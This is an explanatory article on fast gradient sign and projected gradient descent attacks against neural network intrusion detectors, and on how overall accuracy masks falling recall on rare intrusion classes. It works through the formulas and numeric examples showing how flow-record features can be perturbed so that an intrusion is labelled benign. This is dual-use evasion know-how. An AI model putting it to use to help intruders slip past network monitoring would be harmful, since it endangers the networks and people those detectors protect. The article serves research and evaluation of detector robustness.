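# Fast gradient sign attacks on neural network intrusion detectors, and how overall accuracy hides lost recall

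## What a neural intrusion detector sees and decides

A network intrusion detection system monitors network traffic and raises an alarm when some of it looks malicious. Older systems compare traffic against a list of known patterns. Many recent ones use a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands of adjustable weights, which developers train on labelled examples of benign and malicious traffic. A trained network can flag intrusions that match no written rule. But, as with neural networks in general, anyone who can compute how its output responds to each input number can work out small changes to the input that flip its answer. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), one of the oldest and least computationally demanding ways to do this, moves every input number by the same small amount, each in the direction that raises the network's error. Overall accuracy, the figure researchers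 tend to quote first, can be a poor guide to which intrusions the detector misses under such an attack.

Papers in this field use the word "attack" both for malicious network activity and for attempts to fool the detector. Here, "intrusion" means the malicious activity, and "perturbation" means the change to the detector's input.

### From packets to a flow record

Data crosses a network in packets. Each packet has a header, with addresses and sizes, and usually a payload, which holds the content. Most neural intrusion detectors work on a summary of a whole connection. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013) provides the standard vocabulary and defines a flow as a set of packets that pass a measuring point during some time interval and share certain properties. Traditionally those properties are the source and destination addresses,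 the source and destination ports (numbers that identify the program or service at each end) and the transport protocol. A flow record is a row of measurements of one flow.

Much of the research relies on a tool called CICFlowMeter. *A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP* (Wu, Koshovyi and colleagues, 2026) calls its feature set the de facto standard. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity describes how the tool works in *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS*. It combines both directions of a connection into one record and treats the direction of the first packet as forward. It then computes more than 80 features, such as duration, packet counts, packet sizes, gaps between packets and bytes per second, many of them separately for each direction. A flow under TCP, the protocol behind most web pages and logins, normally ends when one side sends a closing packet. UDP, which carries short exchanges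 such as name lookups, has no closing packet, so the tool ends the flow after a timeout. Until a flow ends, the detector has no finished record to classify, a drawback that *IoTGeM* (2024) points out.

Flow records can be built from packet headers alone, so they work even when the payload is encrypted. *Towards a Standard Feature Set for Network Intrusion Detection System Datasets* (2021) notes that most routers and switches can already export them. However, the records contain none of the payload's content.

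Some real rows make this concrete. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 is a benchmark that the institute and Canada's Communications Security Establishment recorded in 2018 on a mock company network of 420 machines and 30 servers. A catalogue entry for it, *CSE CIC IDS2018*, reprints a few records from 1 March 2018, among them these three:

| Feature | Remote desktop, labelled benign | Remote desktop, labelled infiltration | Name lookup, labelled infiltration |
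|---|---|---|---|
| Start time | 09:56:59 | 09:57:00 | 09:57:00 |
| Duration (seconds) | 4.05 | 1.40 | 0.0003 |
| Packets forward / backward | 14 / 7 | 8 / 7 | 1 / 1 |
| Bytes forward / backward | 1,386 / 392 | 1,148 / 1,581 | 46 / 62 |
| Bytes per second | 439 | 1,946 | 356,436 |

In the infiltration scenario, a victim opens a malicious document from an email, and the intruder then scans the internal network from the victim's machine. The two remote desktop records differ, but the differences don't clearly indicate an intruder.

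Some of the labels may also be wrong. The institute assigned them using its schedule of staged intrusions, along with addresses, ports and protocol. That day's schedule has an infiltration starting at 9:57, and the benign connection began one second earlier. The reprinted rows omit the addresses, so they aren't enough to establish whether timing determined the label. Still, an infiltration label on a two-packet name lookup is somewhat suspicious, and the catalogue entry warns that researchers have found errors in the dataset's staging, features and labels. A detector's infiltration score therefore partly measures its agreement with questionable labels.

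### Scaling the features

A byte rate of 356,436 would outweigh a packet count of 1 if both went into a neural network unscaled. Developers therefore first put the features on a common scale, usually in one of two ways.

Range scaling uses the smallest and largest values of each feature: x′ = (x − min) / (max − min), which runs from 0 to 1. Doubling the result and subtracting 1 gives a range from −1 to 1. Standardisation uses the mean and the standard deviation, a measure of typical spread: z = (x − mean) / standard deviation. An Imperial College course page, *Preprocessing your features*, gives the example of a feature with the values 1, 2 and 0. Range scaling turns them into 0.5, 1 and 0, and standardisation turns them into 0, 1.22 and −1.22.

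The choice of scaling matters because researchers measure the perturbation size, ε, in scaled units, so the same ε can mean very different changes in two papers. Papadopoulos, Thornewill von Essen and colleagues (2021), in *Launching Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems for IoT*, scaled their features to between −1 and 1, so a change of 0.1 is a twentieth of a feature's range. elShehaby and Matrawy (2025), in *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, standardised theirs, so 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation. Their scaled values still reached around ±1,000, and on a feature that filled that span, 0.1 would be one part in 20,000.

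With range scaling, one extreme value can push the other values close together. If the byte rates in the table are scaled with zero as the minimum and the name lookup as the maximum, the two remote desktop records land at 0.0012 and 0.0055. One rate is over four times the other, but a change of 0.1 would be more than twenty times the gap between their scaled values.

### From scaled features to a label

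The scaled record enters the network as a list of numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the numbers by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The next layer does the same with the results. The smallest detector that elShehaby and Matrawy tested has 78 inputs, one layer of 64 such units and a single output.

A binary detector needs only one output to separate benign records from intrusions. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), usually converts the raw output z into a score between 0 and 1. The detector labels a record an intrusion if its score reaches a threshold, often 0.5. At that threshold, the detector would raise an alarm if the infiltration record above scored 0.62, but would label it benign if it scored 0.48. Lowering the threshold catches more intrusions but also produces more false alarms.

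A multi-class detector has one output for each class and assigns the class with the highest score. Papadopoulos and colleagues built one with five outputs, for normal traffic, reconnaissance, two kinds of flood and information theft. Their binary detector has two outputs and also picks the higher score. Suppose a multi-class detector gives the infiltration record 0.41 for infiltration, 0.38 for benign and 0.21 for botnet. The label is correct, but the margin, which is the true class's score minus the highest other score, is only 0.03. If 0.02 moved from infiltration to benign, the detector would label the record benign and raise no alert. If botnet overtook infiltration instead, the attack type would be wrong, but an analyst would still get an alert.

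### Counting the errors

A confusion matrix counts the test records by true class and assigned label. Here is an invented one for a binary detector and 1,000 records:

| | Labelled benign | Labelled intrusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly benign | 891 | 9 | 900 |
| Truly an intrusion | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The 80 intrusions that the detector caught are true positives (TP), and the 20 it missed are false negatives (FN). The 9 false alarms are false positives (FP), and the other 891 benign records are true negatives (TN). The standard measures follow from these counts:

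- Accuracy is the share of all records with the right label: (TP + TN) / all = 971 / 1,000 = 97.1%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine: TP / (TP + FP) = 80 / 89 = 89.9%.
- Recall is the share of intrusions that the detector catches: TP / (TP + FN) = 80 / 100 = 80%.
- The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of benign records that set off an alarm: FP / (FP + TN) = 9 / 900 = 1%.
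- F1 combines precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 84.7%.

Even a 1% false alarm rate produces 10,000 false alarms a day on a network with a million benign flows a day. With more than two classes, the confusion matrix has a row and a column for each class. Each class's recall is the number of correct labels in its row divided by the row's total.

### Why the classes are uneven, and why that matters

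Most traffic on most networks is benign, and intrusions differ enormously in how many connections they make. A denial-of-service flood (DoS, or DDoS when it comes from many machines at once) works by volume and can leave a record for every connection it opens, while someone who steals a file may need only one connection.

The class counts are correspondingly uneven. *NetFlow v3 Datasets* (Luay, Layeghy and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with 20.1 million flows. About 87% are benign and 1.3 million belong to distributed floods, while web intrusions such as database injection account for only 2,538, roughly one flow in 8,000. Bot-IoT, a dataset of traffic from a simulated network of internet-connected devices, is mostly attack traffic. In the test set that Papadopoulos and colleagues used, floods make up 97.5% of 733,705 records, while benign traffic has 107 records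 and information theft has 14. Missing one more theft record lowers recall on that class by about seven percentage points. *Evaluating MCC for Low-Frequency Cyberattack Detection in Imbalanced Intrusion Detection Data* (2025) uses a similarly small class, with 36 infiltration records against 20,000 benign ones.

Class shares also depend on how the test set was assembled. *Evaluation of AutoML Frameworks for IDS under Imbalanced Data Conditions* (2026) finds that remote-to-local intrusions, in which an outsider gains access to a machine, make up 0.79% of the training records and 12.22% of the test records in NSL-KDD, an older benchmark.

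When some classes are much more common than others, a detector can have high overall accuracy while missing most of the rare ones. In the test data of *ST-GAT* (2026), always answering "benign" would be right for 73.7% of the time windows and would detect nothing. Real detectors do better than that but still favor the common classes, as researchers have long known. In 1999 the KDD conference ran a contest on intrusion records which, according to the task description, *Intrusion Detector Learning*, came from a simulated military network. Elkan (1999), in *Results of the KDD'99 Classifier Learning Contest*, published the winner's confusion matrix. Dividing its correct labels by the 311,029 test records gives an accuracy of 92.7%, a figure that Elkan did not calculate. Recall was 97.1% on floods but 13.2% on user-to-root intrusions, in which someone with an ordinary account seizes full control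 of the machine. The winner labeled 30 of these 228 intrusions correctly and 168 as normal. The gap is smaller in modern networks, but it remains. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) reports 99.5% accuracy for the best single model on CICIDS2017, the predecessor of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with an average recall of 75.2% on the rare classes. Neither the contest nor this later test used perturbed inputs.

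The 1999 organisers evidently thought the rare classes mattered, because they gave entries 2 penalty points for passing a flood as normal, 3 for a user-to-root intrusion and 4 for a remote-to-local one. More recently, ENISA (2026), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, found that distributed floods made up 51.3% of the incidents it recorded, but rated financially motivated activity, above all ransomware, as the most damaging in the short term. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2026 Separates Volume From Impact* (Hinton, 2026) reports that operators in critical sectors describe the floods as "noise". ENISA's figure counts incidents, and one flood can produce a million flow records, so the imbalance in a dataset is likely to be far steeper. Wu and colleagues, who worked with the telecoms supplier Ericsson, however, treat floods as a serious threat in their own right, with recent ones exceeding 30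 terabits per second. A telephone network operator might well fear a missed flood more than a missed password theft.

### The usual test

In most experiments with FGSM on these detectors, researchers train a network on clean records, measure it on clean test records, then perturb the test records and measure it again without changing the weights. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe an attacker who controls the data and tries to get past the deployed model. This is called evasion, as opposed to poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data.

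The attacker in these experiments also knows a great deal about the detector. NIST, the US standards institute, maintains a taxonomy of such threats in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* summarises its distinction between a white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attacker, who has only limited access. FGSM in its basic form is a white-box method because it needs the gradient of the loss. The loss measures how wrong the network's output is, and the gradient gives, for each feature, how fast the loss changes as that feature changes. Computing the gradient takes the network's weights and the record's true label. Intruders know that their own traffic is malicious, but few outsiders will have a copy of a company's detector and its weights. The results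 therefore describe a well-informed attacker and give little indication of how common such attackers are.

The researchers change the numbers in the flow record and send no altered traffic, which makes this a feature-space perturbation. elShehaby and Matrawy defend this shortcut by arguing that any evasive change to real traffic must eventually show up in the features. That is true, but a change to the features may not correspond to any possible traffic. The arithmetic can produce a record with 14.3 forward packets, or one whose byte rate disagrees with its own byte count and duration.

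## How the fast gradient sign method changes a flow record

FGSM was first used in image recognition, to support an explanation of why neural networks are easy to fool. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that the networks are too linear, whereas researchers had previously suspected their extreme nonlinearity. In a linear function, many tiny changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output. If the explanation was right, a quick calculation that treats the network as linear should be enough to fool it. The method succeeded on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, where changes of 0.25 per pixel gave a simple classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a more powerful network one of 89.4%.

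### The formula

For a scaled flow record x with true label y, the perturbed record is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

J(x, y) is the loss, here the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true label, so a confident correct answer has a loss near zero. The sign function turns each number in the gradient ∇J into +1, −1 or 0, so each feature rises by ε, falls by ε or stays the same. The attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the record to raise the loss. Developers do a similar calculation in training, but they differentiate the loss with respect to the weights and adjust those to lower it. The method is fast because one backward pass through the network gives the whole gradient.

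The sign function follows from the limit on each feature. Call the gradient g and the change to the record δ. For a small change, the loss is roughly a straight-line function of the features:

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants the largest possible sum while no feature moves by more than ε. A big change to one feature uses up none of the allowance for another, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. The most that gᵢδᵢ can reach is ε|gᵢ|, when δᵢ is ε with the sign of gᵢ. Doing this for every feature gives the FGSM formula and raises the linearised loss by

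ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

As long as the straight-line approximation holds, no other change within the limit does better.

*Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which describes an earlier version of the software that Papadopoulos and colleagues used, mistakenly omits the sign function from its formula for the fast gradient sign method. Without the sign function, each feature moves in proportion to its gradient, which is a different method that *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) calls the fast gradient value method. Features with small gradients then barely move, even though the attack's limit allows them to change more.

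### A worked example

Take an invented binary detector with three features, no hidden layers and the raw output

z = 2x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.5

The sigmoid of z is the probability p of an intrusion. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the detector raises an alarm if z is at least 0. An intrusion with feature values 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6 has z = 0.3 and p = 0.574, so the detector catches it.

The loss for an intrusion is −ln(p), and its gradient with respect to each feature is (p − 1) times that feature's weight. Since p − 1 is negative, each gradient has the opposite sign to the weight. At ε = 0.1, FGSM does this:

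| Weight | Value | Gradient of the loss | New value | Effect on z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.851 | 0.3 | −0.20 |
| −1.5 | 0.2 | +0.638 | 0.3 | −0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.213 | 0.5 | −0.05 |

The raw output falls by 0.4, from 0.3 to −0.1. The probability falls from 0.574 to 0.475, and the intrusion passes as benign.

There are eight ways to move three features by 0.1 up or down, and only this one avoids the alarm. The next best brings z to exactly 0, which still triggers it, so random noise of the same size would usually fail. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that noise with an average of zero has, on average, no effect on a weighted sum, because the increases and decreases cancel. The version without the sign function also fails here, because it lowers z by only 0.277, to 0.023.

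The linear formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.170, but it rises by 0.190 because the loss curve bends upward. The bend doesn't affect the choice of direction, because the loss in this detector depends on the features only through z, and the worst change is the one that lowers z the most. FGSM finds that change exactly for this kind of detector, which is called logistic regression. In a network with hidden layers, the gradient can change direction along the way, so a single step based on the starting gradient may miss the worst change at larger ε.

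The fall in z also grows with the number of features, because it equals ε times the number of features times the average size of a weight. With the example's average of 1.33 and ε = 0.1, z would fall by 1.3 in a detector with ten features and by 10.4 in one with 78. This is only a rough guide, because the weights in real networks don't stay the same size as inputs are added. elShehaby and Matrawy use similar reasoning to explain why a shallow detector with 78 features withstands FGSM better than a digit classifier with 784 pixels.

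### Several classes, and a chosen label

A multi-class detector usually turns its raw outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each raw output and divides by the total. The loss is still the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. For each feature, the gradient is

Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) × (rate at which the raw output of class k changes with the feature)

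where yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Recall the infiltration record with probabilities of 0.41 for infiltration, 0.38 for benign and 0.21 for botnet. The three factors are −0.59, 0.38 and 0.21. The FGSM step tries to lower the infiltration output while raising both of the others, with more weight on whichever is already more probable. One set of feature changes usually can't do all of that well, and nothing in the formula favors the benign label over another intrusion type.

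An attacker who wants a particular label t can use the targeted form:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇J(x, t))

The targeted form reverses the sign because the attacker now wants to lower the loss measured against t. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) prints the two forms side by side, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits the targeted one to Kurakin and colleagues in 2016. The terms can be confusing because machine learning papers often call the true label "the target". *Evaluating Deep Learning-based NIDS in Adversarial Settings* (Mohammadian, Habibi Lashkari and Ghorbani, 2022) prints the untargeted formula, with a plus sign, and calls its label the target label.

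The choice of form can decide whether an analyst gets an alarm. Suppose the infiltration record has just two features, and measure the other raw outputs relative to infiltration's. Raising feature A by 1 adds 1 to both benign and botnet. Raising feature B by 1 adds 1 to benign but takes 3 from botnet. The untargeted step raises A and lowers B, because 0.38 × 1 − 0.21 × 3 is negative. The step targeted at benign raises both. At ε = 0.2 the probabilities come out as follows:

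| | Infiltration | Benign | Botnet | Assigned label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | 0.410 | 0.380 | 0.210 | Infiltration |
| Untargeted | 0.326 | 0.302 | 0.372 | Botnet |
| Targeted at benign | 0.367 | 0.507 | 0.126 | Benign |

Both perturbations make the detector mislabel one infiltration flow, so recall on that class falls equally. Only the targeted perturbation lets the intruder avoid triggering an alarm. The untargeted one lowers the infiltration probability further, which is all its formula is designed to do.

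With two classes there is only one wrong label, so the untargeted and targeted forms of the attack change an intrusion record in the same way. The untargeted form uses the gradient (p − 1)∇z and adds the step. The form targeted at benign uses the gradient of −ln(1 − p), which is p∇z, and subtracts the step. Since p − 1 is negative and p is positive, both move every feature against the sign of ∇z. In the worked example, the targeted gradients are 1.149, −0.862 and 0.287, and reversing their signs gives the same three changes as before. The result also holds for a softmax over two outputs, with z as the difference between them.

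The untargeted form pushes a benign record toward the intrusion label, while the form targeted at benign pushes it further away from that label.

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the targeted and untargeted forms on a binary detector and, at ε = 1, measured accuracies of 92.7% and 76.8% respectively. If benign had been the target throughout, the two forms would have differed only on benign records. These made up just 0.015% of the test records, so the accuracies should have been almost identical. The target was therefore probably not benign for many of the intrusions.

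### Which records to perturb

Intruders generally can't control other people's traffic, so the natural test is to perturb only the intrusion records. Recall then falls while the number of false alarms stays the same. Applying the untargeted formula to the whole test set also turns some benign records into false alarms, so part of the drop in accuracy has little to do with evasion.

In the confusion matrix from the previous section, the detector caught 80 of 100 intrusions and passed 891 of 900 benign records. If a perturbation hides 40 of the 80 detected intrusions, recall halves to 40%, while accuracy falls from 97.1% to 93.1%. If the experimenter also perturbs the benign records and 178 of the 891 become false alarms, accuracy drops to 75.3%, even though the attack hides no more intrusions than before.

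Mohammadian and colleagues trained a multi-class detector on CICIDS2017 and applied FGSM to the 2,777,668 records that it had classified correctly. At ε = 0.01, the perturbation changed the label of 38.22% of them, the figure given in their abstract. Their counts also allow a split between benign records and intrusions, which they did not publish. More than half of the changed records, 585,398 of 1,061,750, were benign ones that the detector now labelled as malicious. The success rate was 26.1% on benign records and 88.5% on intrusions. The combined figure therefore greatly understates the effect on intrusions, though some of the changed intrusions received another intrusion label and would still have raised an alarm.

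This experiment left out records that the detector already misclassified, so the attack's success rate isn't the same as the fall in recall. If clean recall is 80% and half of the caught intrusions are missed after perturbation, recall falls by 40 percentage points, to 40%, assuming the original misses stay missed.

In elShehaby and Matrawy's results, the one-layer detector had 99.4% precision and 100% recall on clean records, and 99.6% precision and 70% recall at ε = 0.1. Those rounded figures imply that false alarms fell from about 6 to about 3 for every 1,000 intrusions in the test set. Perturbing only the intrusions would have left false alarms at 6, and untargeted perturbation of every record should have kept them there or raised them. Two explanations fit the published averages. The attack may have pushed benign records, as well as intrusions, toward the benign class, or it may have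 used the detector's predicted label in place of the true one, which would push existing false alarms back toward benign.

False alarms can still help an attacker. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe how a flood of them can tire analysts until they dismiss a real alert. But the attacker would have to generate the benign traffic or alter someone else's, so this attack should be tested separately. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain*, a review by Alatwi and Morisset (2021), describes such a test by Clements and colleagues on Kitsune, a detector that looks for unusual traffic instead of assigning classes. FGSM hid intrusions in every attempt but made benign traffic look malicious in only 4% of attempts, a difference that a single average would hide.

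### Features that stay put

Clipping is the simplest of several things that can stop a feature from moving by the full ε. Image pixels have a fixed range of values, and software commonly cuts off any value that a perturbation pushes outside it. The same rule can apply to range-scaled flow features. A packet count already at the bottom of its range can't go lower, so a perturbation that would lower it has no effect on that feature. Suppose the first feature in the worked example had started at 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, with the bias adjusted so that z was still 0.3. Clipping would limit its contribution to 0.08 instead of 0.2. The raw output would end at 0.02, and the detector would still catch the intrusion. Standardised features have no fixed range, so the experimenter has to choose limits for each one or leave it unclipped.

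An experimenter can also choose which features FGSM changes. Mohammadian and colleagues multiply the FGSM change by a mask, a list with 1 for each feature that may change and 0 for each that may not. In the linear approximation, the loss then rises by ε times the sum of absolute gradients over the features that may change. Restricting the changes to 14 features from packet headers cut the success rate at ε = 0.01 from 38.22% to 0.46%. But on one slow denial-of-service intrusion, changing all 76 features succeeded on 25% of records, while changing only the forward, backward and flow-based features succeeded on 70%. This result is hard to reconcile with a linear loss, in which letting more features change can only help the attacker.

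FGSM also leaves a feature unchanged when its gradient is zero, because the sign of zero is zero. This can make a detector look more robust than it is. If an intrusion has a raw output z of 20, 32-bit arithmetic rounds its probability p to exactly 1. The factor p − 1 then becomes zero, so every gradient is zero and FGSM returns the record unchanged. Yet a small change to each feature may still be enough to flip the label. In the 78-feature detector above, whose weights add up to 104 in absolute value, shifting every feature by 0.2 in the direction that lowers z would reduce it by 20.8 and flip the label. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient, so it could find these directions even from tiny gradients if they weren't rounded to zero. Computing the loss directly from the raw output, without first rounding the probability, usually avoids the problem. When FGSM fails against a detector, experimenters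 should check how many gradients were exactly zero before calling the detector robust.

### Taking many steps

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat FGSM as a one-step attempt at a harder problem: finding the change within the limit that raises the true loss the most, bends and all. Projected gradient descent (PGD) makes the attempt in many smaller steps:

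xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y)))

The step size α is normally smaller than ε. After each step, the projection Π checks every feature and brings any that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the nearest allowed one. The attacker then computes a fresh gradient at the new position, so the path can turn where the loss surface bends. (Despite the "descent" in its name, this form climbs the loss.)

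On the three-feature detector, PGD ends at the same record that FGSM produces in one step. The signs of the gradient never change, so with α = 0.04 each feature has moved 0.04 after one step, 0.08 after two and 0.12 after three, which the projection cuts back to 0.1. PGD can do better than FGSM only on a detector with hidden layers, where those signs can change between steps.

The attacker can also start PGD from random points within the limit and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no method relying only on gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from digits and small photographs, and it is an open question whether it carries over to flow records, whose features are very uneven.

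PGD is now common in tests on intrusion detectors. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, ran PGD with 40 steps of ε/4 alongside FGSM on standardised flow records. Those steps add up to ten times ε, which is more than enough for a feature to reach one limit and then move to the opposite one. PGD at this setting needs 40 gradient computations per record, while FGSM needs one.

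With full access to the detector, PGD usually does more damage than FGSM at the same ε, but the order can reverse when the attacker has to work on a stand-in model. Raj and colleagues needed a stand-in to attack a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and has no gradient to follow. They computed perturbations on a neural network and fed the results to the forest. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) compared the two methods in this kind of transfer against malware detectors and found that FGSM scored 19.4% higher on average. It attributes this to PGD fitting its changes too closely to the stand-in, while FGSM's single crude step is less specific. Malware files aren't flow records, but the result is a good reason not to assume that the method that is stronger on one model will be stronger on another.

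### The first tests on intrusion data

Within about three years of the image paper, researchers had tried FGSM on NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up version of the 1999 contest data. Rigaki and Elragal (2017) trained a neural network as a stand-in, computed perturbations on it and passed the perturbed records to other classifiers, including a decision tree and a random forest. Rigaki's master's thesis, *Adversarial Deep Learning Against Intrusion Detection Classifiers*, reports falls in accuracy of 5% to 28%. The method assumes that the attacker knows which features the original classifier uses, although the thesis describes the attacker as knowing nothing about that classifier.

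Rigaki considered FGSM poorly suited to this purpose. According to Alatwi and Morisset, it altered every feature, while the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which selects the most influential features, altered about 6% of them. An attacker who has to turn the altered values back into real traffic would much prefer to change only a few.

Wang (2018), in *Deep Learning-Based Intrusion Detection With Adversaries*, gave the attacker full access to a neural detector and compared FGSM with JSMA and two other methods by their effect on AUC. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen intrusion gets a higher intrusion score than a randomly chosen benign record, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Without an attack, the AUC was 0.94. FGSM, the crudest of the four methods, lowered it the most, to 0.44. JSMA lowered it to 0.50, and the Carlini–Wagner method, which searches for the smallest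 change that works, lowered it to 0.80. Wang still considered JSMA the most realistic attack because it changes few features.

In *Intrusion detection systems vulnerability on adversarial examples*, Warzyński and Kołaczek (2018) tested FGSM on a binary detector, also with full access to the model. They presented their results as preliminary and worried mainly about a rise in false negatives.

*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) rates all three experiments as effective at fooling their classifiers. But it marks them down for using an unrepresentative dataset and for only altering rows of numbers, without producing network traffic that would have those values.

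## How accuracy can stay high while recall falls

Every misclassified record lowers accuracy by the same amount, whatever its class. In a test set of 10,000 records, each error lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, so an intrusion type with 20 records can lower it by at most 0.2 points, even if recall for that type falls to zero.

### Accuracy as a weighted average of recalls

Let class k have nₖ of the N test records, and let the detector label cₖ of them correctly. Accuracy is the number of correct labels divided by N. Multiplying and dividing each class's term by nₖ gives

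accuracy = Σₖ cₖ / N = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (cₖ / nₖ)

Here nₖ / N is class k's share of the test records and cₖ / nₖ is its recall, so accuracy is the sum of each class's share times its recall. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the two-class version. Perturbing the test records doesn't change how many belong to each class, so the change in accuracy is the sum of each class's share times its change in recall.

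Take an invented test set of 10,000 records and a multi-class detector:

| Class | Records | Share | Clean recall | Perturbed recall | Correct labels lost | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 8,000 | 80% | 99% | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| Flood | 1,900 | 19% | 99% | 97% | 38 | 0.38 |
| Probe | 80 | 0.8% | 90% | 25% | 52 | 0.52 |
| Privilege escalation | 20 | 0.2% | 75% | 0% | 15 | 0.15 |

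Accuracy falls from 98.88% to 97.83%, while macro recall, the plain average of the four recalls, falls from 90.75% to 55.25%. The two-point drop in recall on floods lowers accuracy more than twice as much as the complete loss of recall on privilege escalation.

The same loss of recall would lower accuracy even less on a network with more benign traffic. If 99% of the records were benign and the mix of intrusions stayed the same, accuracy would fall by about 0.05 points. A gain on benign records can also offset the loss. The detector above raises 80 false alarms. If the perturbation happened to make it label all of those records correctly as benign, accuracy would end at 98.63%, only a quarter of a point below where it started.

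Similar gaps appear in real detectors when the test data change for ordinary reasons. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) tested DREBIN, a detector of malicious Android apps, on two datasets, each with 10,000 benign apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps. Accuracy was 99.4% and recall 96.4% when the malicious apps came from Chinese app stores, but accuracy fell to 98.0% and recall to 84.6% when they came from Google Play, because the classifier had partly learned to recognise the store. If the test data had the same ten-to-one ratio, the lost recall explains about 1.1 of the 1.4 points of lost accuracy, and extra false alarms explain the rest.

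Moczkodan and Ragab (2026), in *Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?*, found a wider gap on CICIDS2017. They trained an LSTM, a neural network that reads flows in sequence, and first tested it on a random sample of the data. Then they made sure no conversation appeared in both the training and test data, and changed how they filled out short sequences. Accuracy fell from 99.85% to 99.64%, while recall on botnet traffic fell from 80% to 22%. Neither experiment involved a perturbation.

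### The accuracy floor

For a binary detector, the identity has two terms:

accuracy = benign share × benign recall + intrusion share × intrusion recall

Accuracy is the average of benign recall and intrusion recall, weighted by each class's share of the records. Benign recall is 1 minus the false alarm rate. If 80% of the records are benign and the detector labels them all correctly, accuracy is still 80% when intrusion recall drops to zero. With a 1% false alarm rate, it is 79.2%. Perturbing the intrusion records can't lower accuracy any further as long as the detector's labels for the benign records stay the same. One detector in the next section had 80% accuracy and zero intrusion recall.

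Accuracy counts correct labels across all records, so an accuracy of 80% doesn't mean that a detector catches four intrusions in five. A score should first be compared with the accuracy of a rule that labels every record negative. In an example from Baygin and colleagues with 100 positives among 10,000 records, that rule has an accuracy of 99.0%. A model that finds 80 of the 100 positives, with 495 false alarms, has an accuracy of 94.9%. An analyst might reasonably complain about the model's six false alarms for every genuine one, but the more accurate rule detects no positives.

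The floor can be much lower in other test sets. Raj and colleagues tested a random forest on 246,283 records, of which 26.9% were benign. After FGSM at ε = 0.05, computed on the stand-in network, the forest's accuracy was 26.6% and its weighted F1, an average of the class F1 scores weighted by class share, was 11.2%. Always answering "benign" would give 26.9% and 11.4%. The forest was therefore probably labelling nearly everything benign, and its remaining accuracy came from records that needed no detection. This inference rests on two averages and is hard to reconcile with Raj and colleagues' description of benign classification as having failed too.

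When most of the test records are floods, as in Bot-IoT, accuracy stays high as long as the detector recognises the floods, however badly it classifies benign traffic and the rarer intrusions.

### Checking published figures

The identity also limits which combinations of accuracy and recall are possible. At worst, every error in the test set falls in one class. Recall on that class is therefore at least

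1 − (1 − accuracy) / class share

or zero if this comes out negative. In the clean example, 1.12% of the labels are wrong. Floods make up 19% of the records, so their recall must be at least 94.1%. For probes and privilege escalation, the formula gives a negative number, so the accuracy of 98.88% guarantees nothing about either.

When a class's share of the data is smaller than the detector's error rate, overall accuracy can't show whether the detector catches any of that class. Web intrusions make up about one flow in 8,000 in the large version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 described earlier, so a detector could miss every one of them and still reach 99.98% accuracy.

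A paper that gives both accuracy and recall for a binary detector allows a stricter check, because the identity then fixes the benign recall:

benign recall = (accuracy − intrusion share × intrusion recall) / benign share

Recall on benign records has to lie between 0 and 1. If intrusions are 20% of the records and recall on them is 50%, accuracy can't exceed 90%, so a paper that reports 95% contains a mistake or takes the two figures from different data. Accuracy is the average of the recalls on the two classes, weighted by each class's share of the records, so it must also lie between those recalls. If the class shares are missing, they can be calculated from the accuracy and the two recalls, but only when the recalls are far apart. Baygin and colleagues show that an accuracy of 90%, with recalls of 91% and 90% rounded to whole percentages, fits any class mix.

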